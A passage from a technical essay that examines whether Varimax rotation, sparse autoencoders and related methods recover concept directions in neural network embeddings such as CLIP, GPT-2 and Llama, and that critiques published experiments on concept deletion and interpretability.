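*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* acknowledges that most real images don't strictly satisfy the assumptions of disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) or independent mechanism analysis (IMA). A butterfly and its background mostly occupy different pixels, but snow also changes the light on everything else in the picture. Both methods also need the encoder's gradients, whereas Varimax needs only the embeddings.

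### Causally linked variables

Varimax can recover correlated variables if there is another source of sparsity. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) studies hidden variables that influence one another over time. It assumes that each observed variable has only one hidden "parent", an assumption called single-parent decoding. In the motivating example, climate, the air pressure at each point on a map might depend on the state of a single region.

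In their standard simulation, 10 hidden variables generated 100 observed ones over 5,000 time steps. Each hidden variable depended on its own previous value and sometimes on those of others. They compared their own method with applying PCA and Varimax and then searching for causal links. When all the relations were linear, both methods recovered the hidden variables with an average correlation of at least 0.95. This held with 5 to 20 hidden variables and as few as 500 time steps. In a separate test on 10 datasets, PCA without Varimax generally mixed the hidden variables.

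This success is consistent with the theorems about loadings. In the linear simulations, Brouillard and colleagues rotated the weight matrix W, which links the hidden variables to the observed ones, rather than the matrix of hidden-variable values. The hidden variables were correlated and Gaussian, so Varimax could not have found them from the kurtosis of their values. Each row of W had one non-zero entry, and its columns were orthonormal. PCA therefore returned W up to a rotation and some sampling error, however strongly the hidden variables were correlated, and Varimax could find the rotation from the zeros in W.

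For CLIP, the equivalent condition is that each of the 512 coordinates depends on only one concept. There is no reason to expect this, because CLIP's matching task doesn't favour any particular coordinates. The method is more promising for data whose columns have their own meaning, such as points on a map.

The procedure also depends on the observed variables being linear functions of the hidden ones. When Brouillard and colleagues used nonlinear functions, many of them close to an absolute value, PCA with Varimax failed to recover the hidden variables. Their own method, which fits these functions with a neural network, did much better.

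### Concepts that exclude one another

Loadings can't be independent when concepts exclude one another or their shares have a fixed total. If every photograph has exactly one class label, one class rules out all the others. Similarly, the topic shares in a document add up to one, so more of one topic means less of the rest.

The size of the dependence is easy to calculate when the k loadings are interchangeable. Let each have variance v and let each pair have covariance c. Their sum never varies, so

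$$0 = kv+k(k-1)c,\qquad\text{and the correlation is}\qquad \frac{c}{v}=-\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

If the classes are equally common and their directions are orthogonal and equally long, this number is also the cosine of the angle between any two class vectors after the mean is subtracted.

| Number of equal classes | Correlation | Angle seen from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
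| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 50 | −0.020 | 91.2° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

With three classes, centring removes all evidence about the axes. The centred classes lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the sum of the fourth powers of their coordinates is the same for every rotation in that plane. Without centring, the columns of Z stay orthogonal, and Varimax can recover all three classes.

This is why Rohe and Zeng skip centring for exclusive groups. They call a combination of such groups with independent factors "troubling", because the loadings are not orthogonal with or without centring. ImageNet resembles this combination, because each photograph has one of 1,000 class labels, but snow or a person can appear in photographs from many classes.

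Exclusion does little harm when there are many rare classes. With 1,000 equal classes, centring moves the streaks only 0.06 degrees from a right angle, and the loading of each class is strongly leptokurtic. An analysis with 50 axes can't separate 1,000 classes, but even with 50 equal groups the streaks would be only 1.2 degrees from a right angle. Centring is therefore the better choice for such data, since it is necessary for the independent concepts and does little harm to the classes. Exclusion is more of a problem with a few large groups. If half the images show animals and the other half show objects, the two concepts share a single axis, whose excess kurtosis is −2.

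If the groups really are exclusive, the analyst can keep only the largest loading in each row after the rotation. Pensky tested this on simulated networks in which each node belonged to one of two groups. In one setting with 500 nodes, the average error of the Varimax loadings was 0.11. Keeping only the largest loading reduced the error to 0.0000, about the same as that of a clustering method designed for such networks.

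Topic models offer another way to avoid the constraint. A common model, latent Dirichlet allocation, draws each document's topic shares from a Dirichlet distribution. These shares are equivalent to independent gamma variables divided by their total, so they are dependent only because of the division. If document lengths follow the matching gamma distribution, multiplying each share by the document's length gives topic amounts that are independent of one another. These amounts are gamma variables, which are always leptokurtic.

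Scaling every embedding to length one is a similar division, because its squared coordinates must then add up to one. If the 512 squared coordinates were interchangeable, any two would have a correlation of only −0.002.

### Bird type and background in Waterbirds

Waterbirds, the dataset on which Zhao and colleagues test concept deletion, combines common concepts with a strong correlation. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of land or water. They made most of the pairs match in the training set:

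| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Waterbirds appear in 23.2% of the images and water in 25.9%. Both frequencies are above the 21.1% threshold, and the excess kurtoses are −0.39 and −0.79. Treated as two on/off concepts, bird type and background would therefore defeat Varimax even if they were independent. In fact their correlation is

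$$\frac{3498\times1057-184\times56}{\sqrt{3682\times1113\times3554\times1241}}\approx0.87.$$

With so strong a correlation, even the best whitened axes would be 30 degrees from the concepts.

Varimax doesn't find those axes either. Suppose bird type and background were the only two concepts in the embeddings. After whitening and Varimax, the first axis would have a correlation of 0.98 with bird type and 0.95 with background. On the second axis, landbirds on water would score 4.4, waterbirds on land −4.6, and all the matching images about −0.1. Only 5% of the images are mismatched, so the scores on this axis are sparse and leptokurtic, and the Varimax criterion is higher for such axes. The angle between the two concept directions doesn't affect these scores, because whitening removes it. Varimax on UD gives a similar result if the concept directions are orthogonal and equally long, with axes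 42 degrees from those directions.

In this simplified case, there would be no separate background axis to delete. Removing the first axis would also erase most of the information about the bird, regardless of its effect on a classifier's accuracy. Real embeddings contain more detail, which could help. For example, if CLIP distinguishes lakes from oceans and each makes up half of the water backgrounds, each has a frequency of about 13% and an excess kurtosis of 2.9. These finer concepts would satisfy the kurtosis assumption but would still be correlated with bird type.

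Balancing the groups doesn't solve the problem for Varimax. Keeping 56 images from each of the four groups would reduce the correlation to zero, but each concept would then appear in half the images and have an excess kurtosis of −2, so Varimax would again be 45 degrees off. Maximizing squared kurtosis would recover the right axes in this balanced set. However, balancing requires labels for bird type and background, and an analyst who has those labels could estimate both directions directly from differences between group averages.

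Without labels, a better option is to fit the rotation on a broader image collection, where water is less common and less closely tied to waterbirds, and then apply it to Waterbirds. DMA may also suit this dataset, since the bird and the background occupy different pixels. Leemann and colleagues tried it on the photographs from which Sagawa and colleagues cut out the birds for Waterbirds. One direction it found ran from mainly black birds to white ones. They had no true concept values for these photographs, so they could compare the directions only with human annotations of the birds' features.

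## What if there are more concepts than dimensions?

A rotation of k axes gives exactly k directions, and k can't exceed d, the number of coordinates in an embedding. Varimax can therefore find at most 512 axes in CLIP's 512-coordinate embeddings, even if the network represents thousands of concepts.

### Superposition

If a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested one part of the idea, that an embedding is the sum of its concepts' vectors. They added an image network's embedding of an elephant to its embedding of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the embedding of a picture with both. In ten further examples, the effect was significant for embeddings but not for raw pixels. This supports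 the claim that concept vectors add, but it doesn't show how many concepts there are. For that, they rely on the argument that the world probably contains more kinds of things than a network has dimensions.

Superposition works only if few concepts are present at once. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value. Suppose an analyst measures a concept by taking the inner product of an embedding with the concept's direction. If the concept is present at strength 1, it contributes 1 to the result. Ten other concepts at the same strength typically shift the result by about 0.14, which is small by comparison, but 500 others shift it by about 1, which makes the measurement useless. Sparsity therefore allows concepts to outnumber the axes, and it also helps Varimax by making the loadings leptokurtic.

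### Three concepts in a plane

Varimax on U can recover two concepts that are not at right angles, but it fails when a third concept lies in the same plane. Let the directions be at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, and let the loadings z₁, z₂ and z₃ be independent, with mean zero, variance one and the same excess kurtosis e > 0. The score on an axis at angle θ is

$$z_1\cos\theta+z_2\cos(\theta-60^\circ)+z_3\cos(\theta-120^\circ).$$

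The squares of the three cosines add up to 3/2 at every angle. The variance is therefore the same in all directions, so PCA has no preferred axes and whitening only changes the scale. The fourth powers also have a constant sum:

$$\cos^4\theta+\cos^4(\theta-60^\circ)+\cos^4(\theta-120^\circ)=\tfrac98.$$

At 0 degrees, for example, the terms are 1, 1/16 and 1/16, and at 30 degrees they are 9/16, 9/16 and 0. Every axis has an excess kurtosis of e/2, and the expected Varimax score is 9 + 9e/4 for every rotation. Sampling noise therefore determines which rotation scores highest on a sample, even though the concepts are sparse and independent. The identification theorems don't apply because they require as many axes as concepts.

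The structure is still obvious in a scatter plot. Suppose each of three concepts is present in 5% of images, with varying strength. About 86% of the images contain none of them and fall on a single point. Of the rest, 95% contain exactly one concept and lie on one of three streaks.

Fourth powers can't reveal these streaks. As an axis turns, each concept contributes a constant plus waves that repeat every 180 and 90 degrees. For three equal concepts spaced 60 degrees apart, the waves cancel, so the total is the same at every angle.

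FastICA's criterion, the sum of squared excess kurtoses, doesn't vary with the angle either, for the same reason. Skewness does vary with the angle if the concepts are on/off, but the sum of squared skewnesses is highest for axes at 15 and 105 degrees. Each of these axes is 15 degrees from one of the outer concepts, and the middle concept is 45 degrees from both axes. No criterion could give each of the three concepts its own axis, because there are only two axes.

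The row-rotation test of Zhao and colleagues would miss the streaks too. Rotating every row at random replaces the expected score with its average over all angles, which changes nothing when the score is the same at every angle. An analyst could do better by comparing directions, taking the images far from the centre and counting the pairs whose cosine exceeds 0.99 in absolute value. About a third of the pairs would qualify if the images lie on the three streaks, compared with 9% after random rotation.

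### Identifiable, but hard to estimate

The data do determine the three directions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) cites an earlier theorem that applies to any number of concepts with independent, non-Gaussian loadings. Under these conditions, the directions are identifiable, up to order and scale, if and only if no two of them lie on the same line.

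Wang and Seigal extend the theory to mixtures with one Gaussian loading. With three concepts in a plane, the direction of the concept with the Gaussian loading may be undetermined. For almost every choice of directions in d dimensions, up to d(d − 1)/2 concepts are identifiable, which is 130,816 when d is 512.

Estimating the directions can still take an enormous amount of data. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study q concepts with evenly spaced directions in a plane. The three-concept example is the case q = 3. Assuming that the loadings are independent, symmetric and identically distributed, they prove that no cumulant below order 2q depends on the rotation. (Cumulants are combinations of moments, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis times the squared variance.) For three concepts, an analyst therefore needs at least sixth powers, and must examine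 them one direction at a time because their sum over two perpendicular axes is again the same for every rotation.

With ten concepts, the directions are 18 degrees apart. If each loading has an excess kurtosis of 4, Xiao and colleagues calculate that finding the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with 75% probability requires at least 60.3 million observations, even if the analyst already knows the number of concepts, their spacing and the distribution of their loadings. When there are already many concepts, each additional one multiplies the requirement by about 4.6 to 10.7. Evenly spaced directions in a plane are an especially hard case, because uneven spacing can make the covariance depend on the rotation.

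Knowing the directions isn't enough to recover the loadings either, because two coordinates can't determine three unknowns. In the example,

$$y_{60^\circ}=y_{0^\circ}+y_{120^\circ},$$

so an image with only the middle concept has the same embedding as an image with both outer ones. If the concepts are on/off and each appears in 5% of images, the first explanation is correct 95% of the time. Sparse methods rely on this and prefer the explanation with the fewest concepts.

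### How sparse autoencoders work

Overcomplete sparse coding still uses the model a ≈ zY', but Y has more columns than there are dimensions, and each input can have only a small number s of non-zero loadings. This limit removes the freedom to rotate, since a general rotation would mix the loadings and make most of them non-zero.

Finding the best s loadings for an input is computationally hard in general. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a formula that computes them in one step:

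$$z=\sigma\big((a-b)W\big),\qquad \hat a=zY'+b.$$

The matrix W converts the embedding into one raw score per concept, b is an offset, and the function σ sets most of the scores to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the s largest scores. An older design replaces negative scores with zero (ReLU) and penalizes the sum of the loadings (an L1 penalty). Training adjusts W, Y and b by gradient descent to bring the reconstruction â close to a. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a typical setup, in which embeddings with 768 coordinates get a dictionary of 4,096 directions, with 40 active at a time.

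Most SAEs allow only positive loadings, so a concept that varies in both directions from zero needs two opposite columns in Y. Nelson and colleagues therefore also test a version that keeps the s scores with the largest absolute values.

### What the recovery proofs require

Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on unlimited data from the same source have nearly the same directions and loadings, up to a signed permutation, under four conditions:

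1. Both reconstruct almost every input with a small error.
2. Take the concepts active in either of two inputs. Any combination z of these concepts must produce a vector zY' whose squared length is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times that of z. This means that their directions are close to perpendicular.
3. Concepts appear in varied combinations, and no two always appear together.
4. The strengths of the active concepts vary over a continuous range.

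If δ and the data distribution are fixed, the differences between the two SAEs vanish as the reconstruction error approaches zero. The theorem is about agreement between training runs, which Nelson and colleagues call a prerequisite for finding true concepts, not a substitute for finding them.

In the three-concept example, the second condition holds with δ = 0.5 if no image shows more than one of the concepts, because any two images then involve at most two directions. The condition fails if some images show two concepts, because a pair of images can then involve all three directions, and the loadings (1, −1, 1) produce a vector of length zero. Nelson and colleagues also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well with different loadings, so a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable loadings.

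Other proofs also depend on sparsity. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that SAEs don't recover the true features in general, but do in the limit where almost every input contains at most one feature. The proof requires at least as many dictionary columns as features. It also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, which allows directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees but not at 0, 60 and 120. The identifiability theorem in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also limits the number of features per input, but doesn't require knowing the total number of features in advance.

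*Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the shortage of dimensions by modelling differences between paired embeddings. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels every concept that stays the same within a pair. A sparse model can recover the changes, up to order and scale, if there are no more changing concepts than dimensions, their directions are linearly independent, and the changes are sufficiently varied. Each pair may differ in several unknown concepts. An analyst could also try Varimax on these differences, but the changes would have to be independent and leptokurtic.

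### Features that differ between training runs

In practice, SAEs trained on the same data often learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

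In a larger experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions and 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The table compares this design with others at similar sparsity. A stable feature reappears in at least 95% of runs, and an unstable one in at most 5%.

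| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In these four rows, better reconstruction comes with less stability. Increasing the number of active features in a TopK SAE from 32 to 80 also raises the explained variance, from 86.2% to 90.2%, but lowers the stable share from 61.9% to 49.9%. Longer training improves stability only up to a point. About 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), ten times the study's usual amount.

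The unstable features matter less for reconstruction, but they are not pure noise, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that they span nearly the same subspace in every run, even though the individual directions change. To see whether crowding could cause the instability, they built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. This resembles the three-concept example, where the plane is clear from the data but the directions within it are much less so.

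Similar directions can still have different loadings. Nelson and colleagues matched the directions of separately trained TopK SAEs and compared which concepts were active for each input. For the language model Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but of the concepts active in either run, only 40% were active in both. For the image model DINOv2, the figures were 0.84 and 52%.

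Their most elaborate version adds a penalty for violating the second condition and computes the loadings in several steps. On artificial data with random directions, it raised the overlap from 11% to 99.7%. On real data, it reconstructed both models' embeddings better than the plain TopK SAE but had lower overlaps, at 38% for Pythia and 36% for DINOv2. Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the remaining obstacle.

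*Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a modified training method improves agreement between seeds on the language model Gemma 2 2B. It also cautions that the gains from archetypal SAEs, a design meant to improve stability, come from starting runs at the same initial values. Stability tests should therefore vary the initial values as well.

These problems add to the work of using SAEs. The analyst has to choose the dictionary size, the sparsity and the type of SAE, and then train several copies to learn which features to trust. Gerasimov and colleagues normally trained each copy on a billion tokens. Varimax needs one SVD and a search over rotations, but it can't represent the extra concepts.

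Readable features don't solve the stability problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations of the remaining features could still score well.

### Curved concepts

Some concepts lie along a smooth curve or surface rather than in a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, colours and temperatures this way. Moving an embedding gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's output gradually, so the shape affects what the model does.

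If the seven days of the week were equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, the Varimax score would again be the same at every angle. That would be correct, because the concept is the circle itself and the plane has no natural pair of axes. In the three-concept example, the score is the same at every angle even though the plane does contain distinct concept directions.

An SAE can represent a curve with a few features that span the space containing it, or with many features that each cover a short piece. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of both, with more features than the shape requires. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Many different sets of pieces can cover the same curve equally well, which may also explain part of the disagreement between training runs. In artificial data with four known shapes in each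 input, SAEs captured the shapes most compactly with about four active features.

### Local factor models

Another response is to divide the embedding space into regions and give each one its own low-rank description. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analyzers. In region c, an embedding follows Anderson and Rubin's factor model, with the region's own centre μ_c and weights Λ_c:

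$$a=\mu_c+\Lambda_c f+\varepsilon.$$

The factors in f are again independent and Gaussian, and ε is noise. Shafran and colleagues trained such mixtures on 100 million embeddings from each of several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The mixtures had 1,000 to 32,000 regions, with ten factors in each region.

Several neighbouring regions can together approximate a curved concept, just as short straight lines can approximate a circle. For 61% of the regions examined, an automated judge found that at least one of the three nearest regions had the same theme. On a benchmark that tests whether a method can locate a city's continent in Gemma's embeddings, the mixture scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for an SAE and 70.0% for PCA. On a multiple-choice task with Llama, however, PCA scored 74.3% and the mixture 70.5%.

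Within each region, however, the rotation is still not identifiable, because the factors are Gaussian and the model fits equally well after any rotation of the ten factors. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the whole local subspace as the meaningful unit. Yet they also describe single columns of Λ_c. In a region about film and fiction genres, for example, they link one column to fantasy, another to television and a third to detective stories. Even if each column has a clear theme, a rotated set of axes would fit equally well.

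Varimax could choose axes within a region if the real factors there are leptokurtic, which the model assumes they are not. With 32,000 regions, each would contain about 3,100 of the 100 million embeddings on average. That is well above k² = 100 for ten axes, but below the roughly 6,500 that Han and Zhang's sufficient condition gives when its unknown constant is set to one and the excess kurtosis is 1. Using fewer regions would put more embeddings in each, but a larger region is more likely to contain several streaks or a bend.

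## What have experiments on real embeddings found, and do they show that the rotation finds concepts?

Experiments on words and images suggest that rotated axes are easier to name than unrotated ones, and that embeddings of different languages share many preferred axes. The experiments don't yet show that Varimax finds the directions a network uses. The main results on CLIP lack the most important comparison, the same test with unrotated axes.

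### Rotated word embeddings

In *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) trained two kinds of word embedding, skip-gram and GloVe, on 5.3 million English Wikipedia articles. Each method produced a 300-dimensional vector for each of 306,491 words. They then rotated these vectors using several criteria from factor analysis, keeping all 300 dimensions.

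Park and colleagues measured readability with a variant of the word intrusion task. In the standard task, a person sees the five highest-scoring words on an axis together with an intruder, which scores in the lower half on that axis but in the top 10% on another. If people can spot the intruder, the other five words probably share a theme. Park and colleagues considered human testing impractical for so many axes, so they instead divided the average cosine distance from the intruder to the five words by the average distance among the five. At a ratio of 1, the intruder is on average no farther from the five words than they are from one another.

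| Axes | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.102 |

All four rotations raised the ratio, though factor parsimony raised it only slightly. Factor parsimony simplifies only the columns, so that few words load on each axis, while quartimax simplifies only the rows, so that each word loads on few axes. Varimax and parsimax do both, but give the columns very little weight in a matrix this tall. The gain therefore seems to come from describing each word with few axes.

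An orthogonal rotation doesn't change the distances between words, so the comparison with the original axes is fair. However, the ratio measures how close the top words are in the embedding, not whether a person can name what they share. The rotation also improves this ratio almost by design, because Varimax looks for axes with a few large loadings, and words with large loadings on the same axis tend to be close together. If two word vectors of length one both have a loading of 0.8 on an axis, that axis alone adds 0.64 to their cosine similarity, compared with 0.04 if both loadings are 0.2. Across the Varimax axes for skip-gram, the size of the top loadings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the distance ratio.

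The examples suggest that rotation does make the axes easier to read, though they come from parsimax rather than varimax. Park and colleagues picked five axes at random before and after the rotation. One original axis had the top words "householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic", while one rotated axis had "twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet". Another rotated axis had function words such as "that", "which" and "when", so a clear axis may reflect grammar instead of a topic.

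They also looked at the lowest-scoring words on each axis. On average, these were as close together as the highest-scoring words, but axes with one clear end tended to have a less clear opposite end. Choosing the end with the larger loadings raised the Varimax ratio for skip-gram from 1.477 to 2.004, which supports choosing the sign of an axis before naming it.

Rotating all 300 dimensions could also overfit. The number of words is only 3.4 times k², and Han and Zhang's sufficient condition for recovery includes a further logarithmic factor of about 160. Some of the axes could therefore be specific to this vocabulary, and Park and colleagues didn't report whether new data would give the same axes.

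### Matching axes across languages

Comparing languages is a better test of whether the axes are real. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) applied ICA to fastText word embeddings trained on separate text for each language. It then reordered each language's axes to best match the others and measured how strongly the matched axes correlated. The first 100 English axes aligned closely with their Spanish counterparts. Axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals appeared in every language studied, and words with the same meaning scored highly on corresponding axes.

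This result is hard to explain if word embeddings have no preferred axes, because separate samples would then give unrelated axes. Unequal variances can't explain the match either, because ICA whitens the data first. Searching for the best match creates a little agreement by chance, but in 300 dimensions a random axis typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.18 with the closest of 300 perpendicular axes.

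Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, pointed out that this earlier work had not checked how consistent the axes were. They ran ICA several times on the same language and clustered the resulting axes. An axis found in most runs forms a cluster, which separates reproducible axes from those that depend on where the search starts. They then used statistical tests to decide which axes correspond across languages.

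These studies used ICA, not Varimax. The two methods should find similar axes when the loadings are independent and leptokurtic, so the results are encouraging for Varimax on U. The results are less relevant to the CLIP procedure, which rotates UD and keeps the directions orthogonal. Agreement across languages also doesn't show that a network computes with these axes, since it could arise because people write about the same topics in every language.

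### Comparing CLIP's rotated axes with the SVD

Zhao and colleagues compared only two of CLIP's rotated axes, the butterflies and the screws, with raw SVD axes. Their preprint also shows 24 rotated ImageNet axes with their top images and text labels, and six from Waterbirds. The Waterbirds axes include some for particular birds, some for backgrounds and one for several birds. With so many readable axes, the butterfly axis is unlikely to be a lucky exception.

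However, the preprint doesn't show the unrotated counterparts of these extra axes, so we can't tell how much the rotation improved them. People can also find themes in meaningless axes, as Armstrong and Soelberg showed with random employee ratings. In a stronger study, people would name axes without knowing whether they came from Varimax, the SVD or a random rotation. The random rotation matters because the SVD axes might be unusually hard to interpret, in which case almost any rotation would look like an improvement.

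Zhao and colleagues also tried arithmetic with the directions, subtracting the one for a single dog from the one for a group of dogs and adding the one for a bird. The images and descriptions that scored highest on the resulting direction were of groups of birds. They present this as evidence that the directions capture the idea of a group and can transfer it to another animal.

The same result suggests that the axes aren't the only readable ones. Let the two dog directions be y₁ for the group and y₂ for the single dog. If subtracting one from the other isolates "group", then

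$$\frac{y_1-y_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{y_1+y_2}{\sqrt2}$$

would probably stand for "group" and "dog". These are also perpendicular unit vectors, and they are just the original pair turned by 45 degrees. Varimax may prefer "group of dogs" and "single dog" because a photograph usually shows one or the other, which makes the loadings sparse. A person might find "group" and "dog" more useful. This is only one example, and the bird direction may have contributed much of the result, but it shows why a readable axis need not be the uniquely correct one.

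### Reconstruction and fixed vocabularies

Zhao and colleagues measure reconstruction by the cosine similarity between each original embedding and its approximation from k concepts. This similarity rises with k for both CLIP models they tested, and is much higher than SpLiCE's at comparable numbers of concepts. They conclude that their method better balances fidelity and interpretability.

The fidelity comes entirely from the SVD, so it isn't evidence for the choice of axes. The raw SVD axes and randomly rotated axes would give exactly the same curve.

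The comparison with SpLiCE isn't quite even either. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to describe each embedding with a few named concepts from a fixed vocabulary. Varimax can use all k axes for every image and doesn't set small loadings to zero. SpLiCE therefore has a larger error, but its descriptions are shorter and use terms that already have names.

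The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues prove for fixed vocabularies takes the following form. Let the embeddings be A = ZY', and let the columns of W be the vocabulary's vectors. Define

$$\delta = \min_P \lVert WP-Y\rVert_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This measures how much of the true concept directions the vocabulary can't reproduce. For any matrix of word weights Q, they show that

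$$\lVert A-QW'\rVert_F \ge \sigma_k(Z)\,\delta,$$

where σ_k(Z) is the smallest singular value of the true loadings.

To prove this, let N be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to every vocabulary vector. Applying N removes QW' and can't lengthen the error, so the error is at least as large as ZY'N. The length of ZY'N is at least σ_k(Z) times the length of Y'N, which is δ, so the error is at least σ_k(Z)δ. For example, if there is one concept and its direction is 30 degrees from the space that the vocabulary spans, δ is 0.5 and reconstructing the embeddings from the vocabulary loses at least a quarter of their squared length.

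The theorem is correct, but it probably doesn't explain SpLiCE's error, because δ is zero for any vocabulary large enough to span the whole space. A better vocabulary of the same size could then help only by making short descriptions more accurate.

### Deleting concepts from CLIP embeddings

Concept deletion is a more useful test because its result can depend on the rotation. Zhao and colleagues decomposed ViT-B/32 embeddings of three datasets into 50 concepts and deleted the concepts whose text labels related to a misleading cue. The cue is the background in Waterbirds and the camera's location in iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with 182 classes. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is eyeglasses.

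For Waterbirds and CelebA, the table gives the average accuracy, the accuracy in the worst group (such as waterbirds on land), and the gap between them. The middle column is the control, a reconstruction from all 50 concepts.

| | Original embedding | All 50 concepts | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
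| Waterbirds, gap in points | 46.7 | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, gap in points | 7.0 | 3.2 | 7.5 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| iWildCam, macro-recall | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The strongest result is on **Waterbirds**, where worst-group accuracy rose by 22.6 percentage points, a figure Zhao and colleagues highlight in the abstract of the journal version. Almost all of the gain comes from deleting concepts, because reconstruction from all 50 concepts gains only 0.9 points. The result also suggests that real embeddings contain finer distinctions than bird type and background, which let the analyst remove misleading information without losing information about the bird.

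To see what the experiment tests, let t_w and t_l be the text embeddings of "a waterbird" and "a landbird", scaled to length one. The classifier answers "waterbird" when the image embedding has a higher cosine similarity with t_w, which means that

$$a\cdot(t_w-t_l)=\sum_j z_j\,\big(y_j\cdot(t_w-t_l)\big)>0.$$

Each concept adds one term to the classifier's score. For a waterbird on land, the bird might contribute +0.05, the background −0.08 and everything else +0.01. The total is −0.02, so the classifier predicts "landbird". Deleting the background term raises the total to +0.06, which changes the prediction to "waterbird", the correct label.

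The higher accuracy therefore shows that the deleted terms were misleading on balance, but not that each deleted axis was a concept. If the analyst deletes several axes, rotating them among themselves doesn't change the sum of their terms, so the experiment can only test whether the deleted axes together separate background from bird.

The preprint's table has no control that applies the same text rule to unrotated SVD axes, and its row for all 50 concepts deletes nothing. Randomly rotated axes would be another useful control. Deleting 10 of 50 such axes removes, on average, a fifth of the squared length of any direction in that space, whether it represents the background or the bird. If Varimax separates background from bird, it should clearly beat this control under the same selection rule. An even simpler alternative would skip the decomposition and project out the difference between text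 embeddings for land and water backgrounds.

If the embeddings aren't centred first, deleting an axis can also remove part of the average embedding. This changes every image's total score by roughly the same amount, which has the same effect as moving the threshold between the two answers. If CLIP answers "landbird" too often, such a shift could raise both the average and the worst-group accuracy without removing any background information. Zhao and colleagues could have ruled this out by centring the data or by comparing the deletion with a change in the threshold alone.

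The worst group may also be small, since only 56 of the 4,795 images show waterbirds on land. If that was the worst group after deletion, each image changes its accuracy by 1.8 points, and the standard error is about 6.5 points. An increase of more than 20 points would still be hard to attribute to chance, but its exact size would be uncertain.

**iWildCam.** Accuracy tripled from 6.23% to 18.8%, yet this is weak evidence that the classifier learned to ignore locations. Macro-recall calculates the share of correct answers within each class and then averages these shares over the classes. Always guessing the same class gives a macro-recall of 1/182, or about 0.0055. The classifier reached 0.006 after deletion, and before deletion it was below the score for a constant guess. The deletion may mainly have moved its answers towards a common class. (The preprint also reports a "micro-F1" of 0.003,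 but this measure equals accuracy when every image has one label, so the figure is probably macro-F1.)

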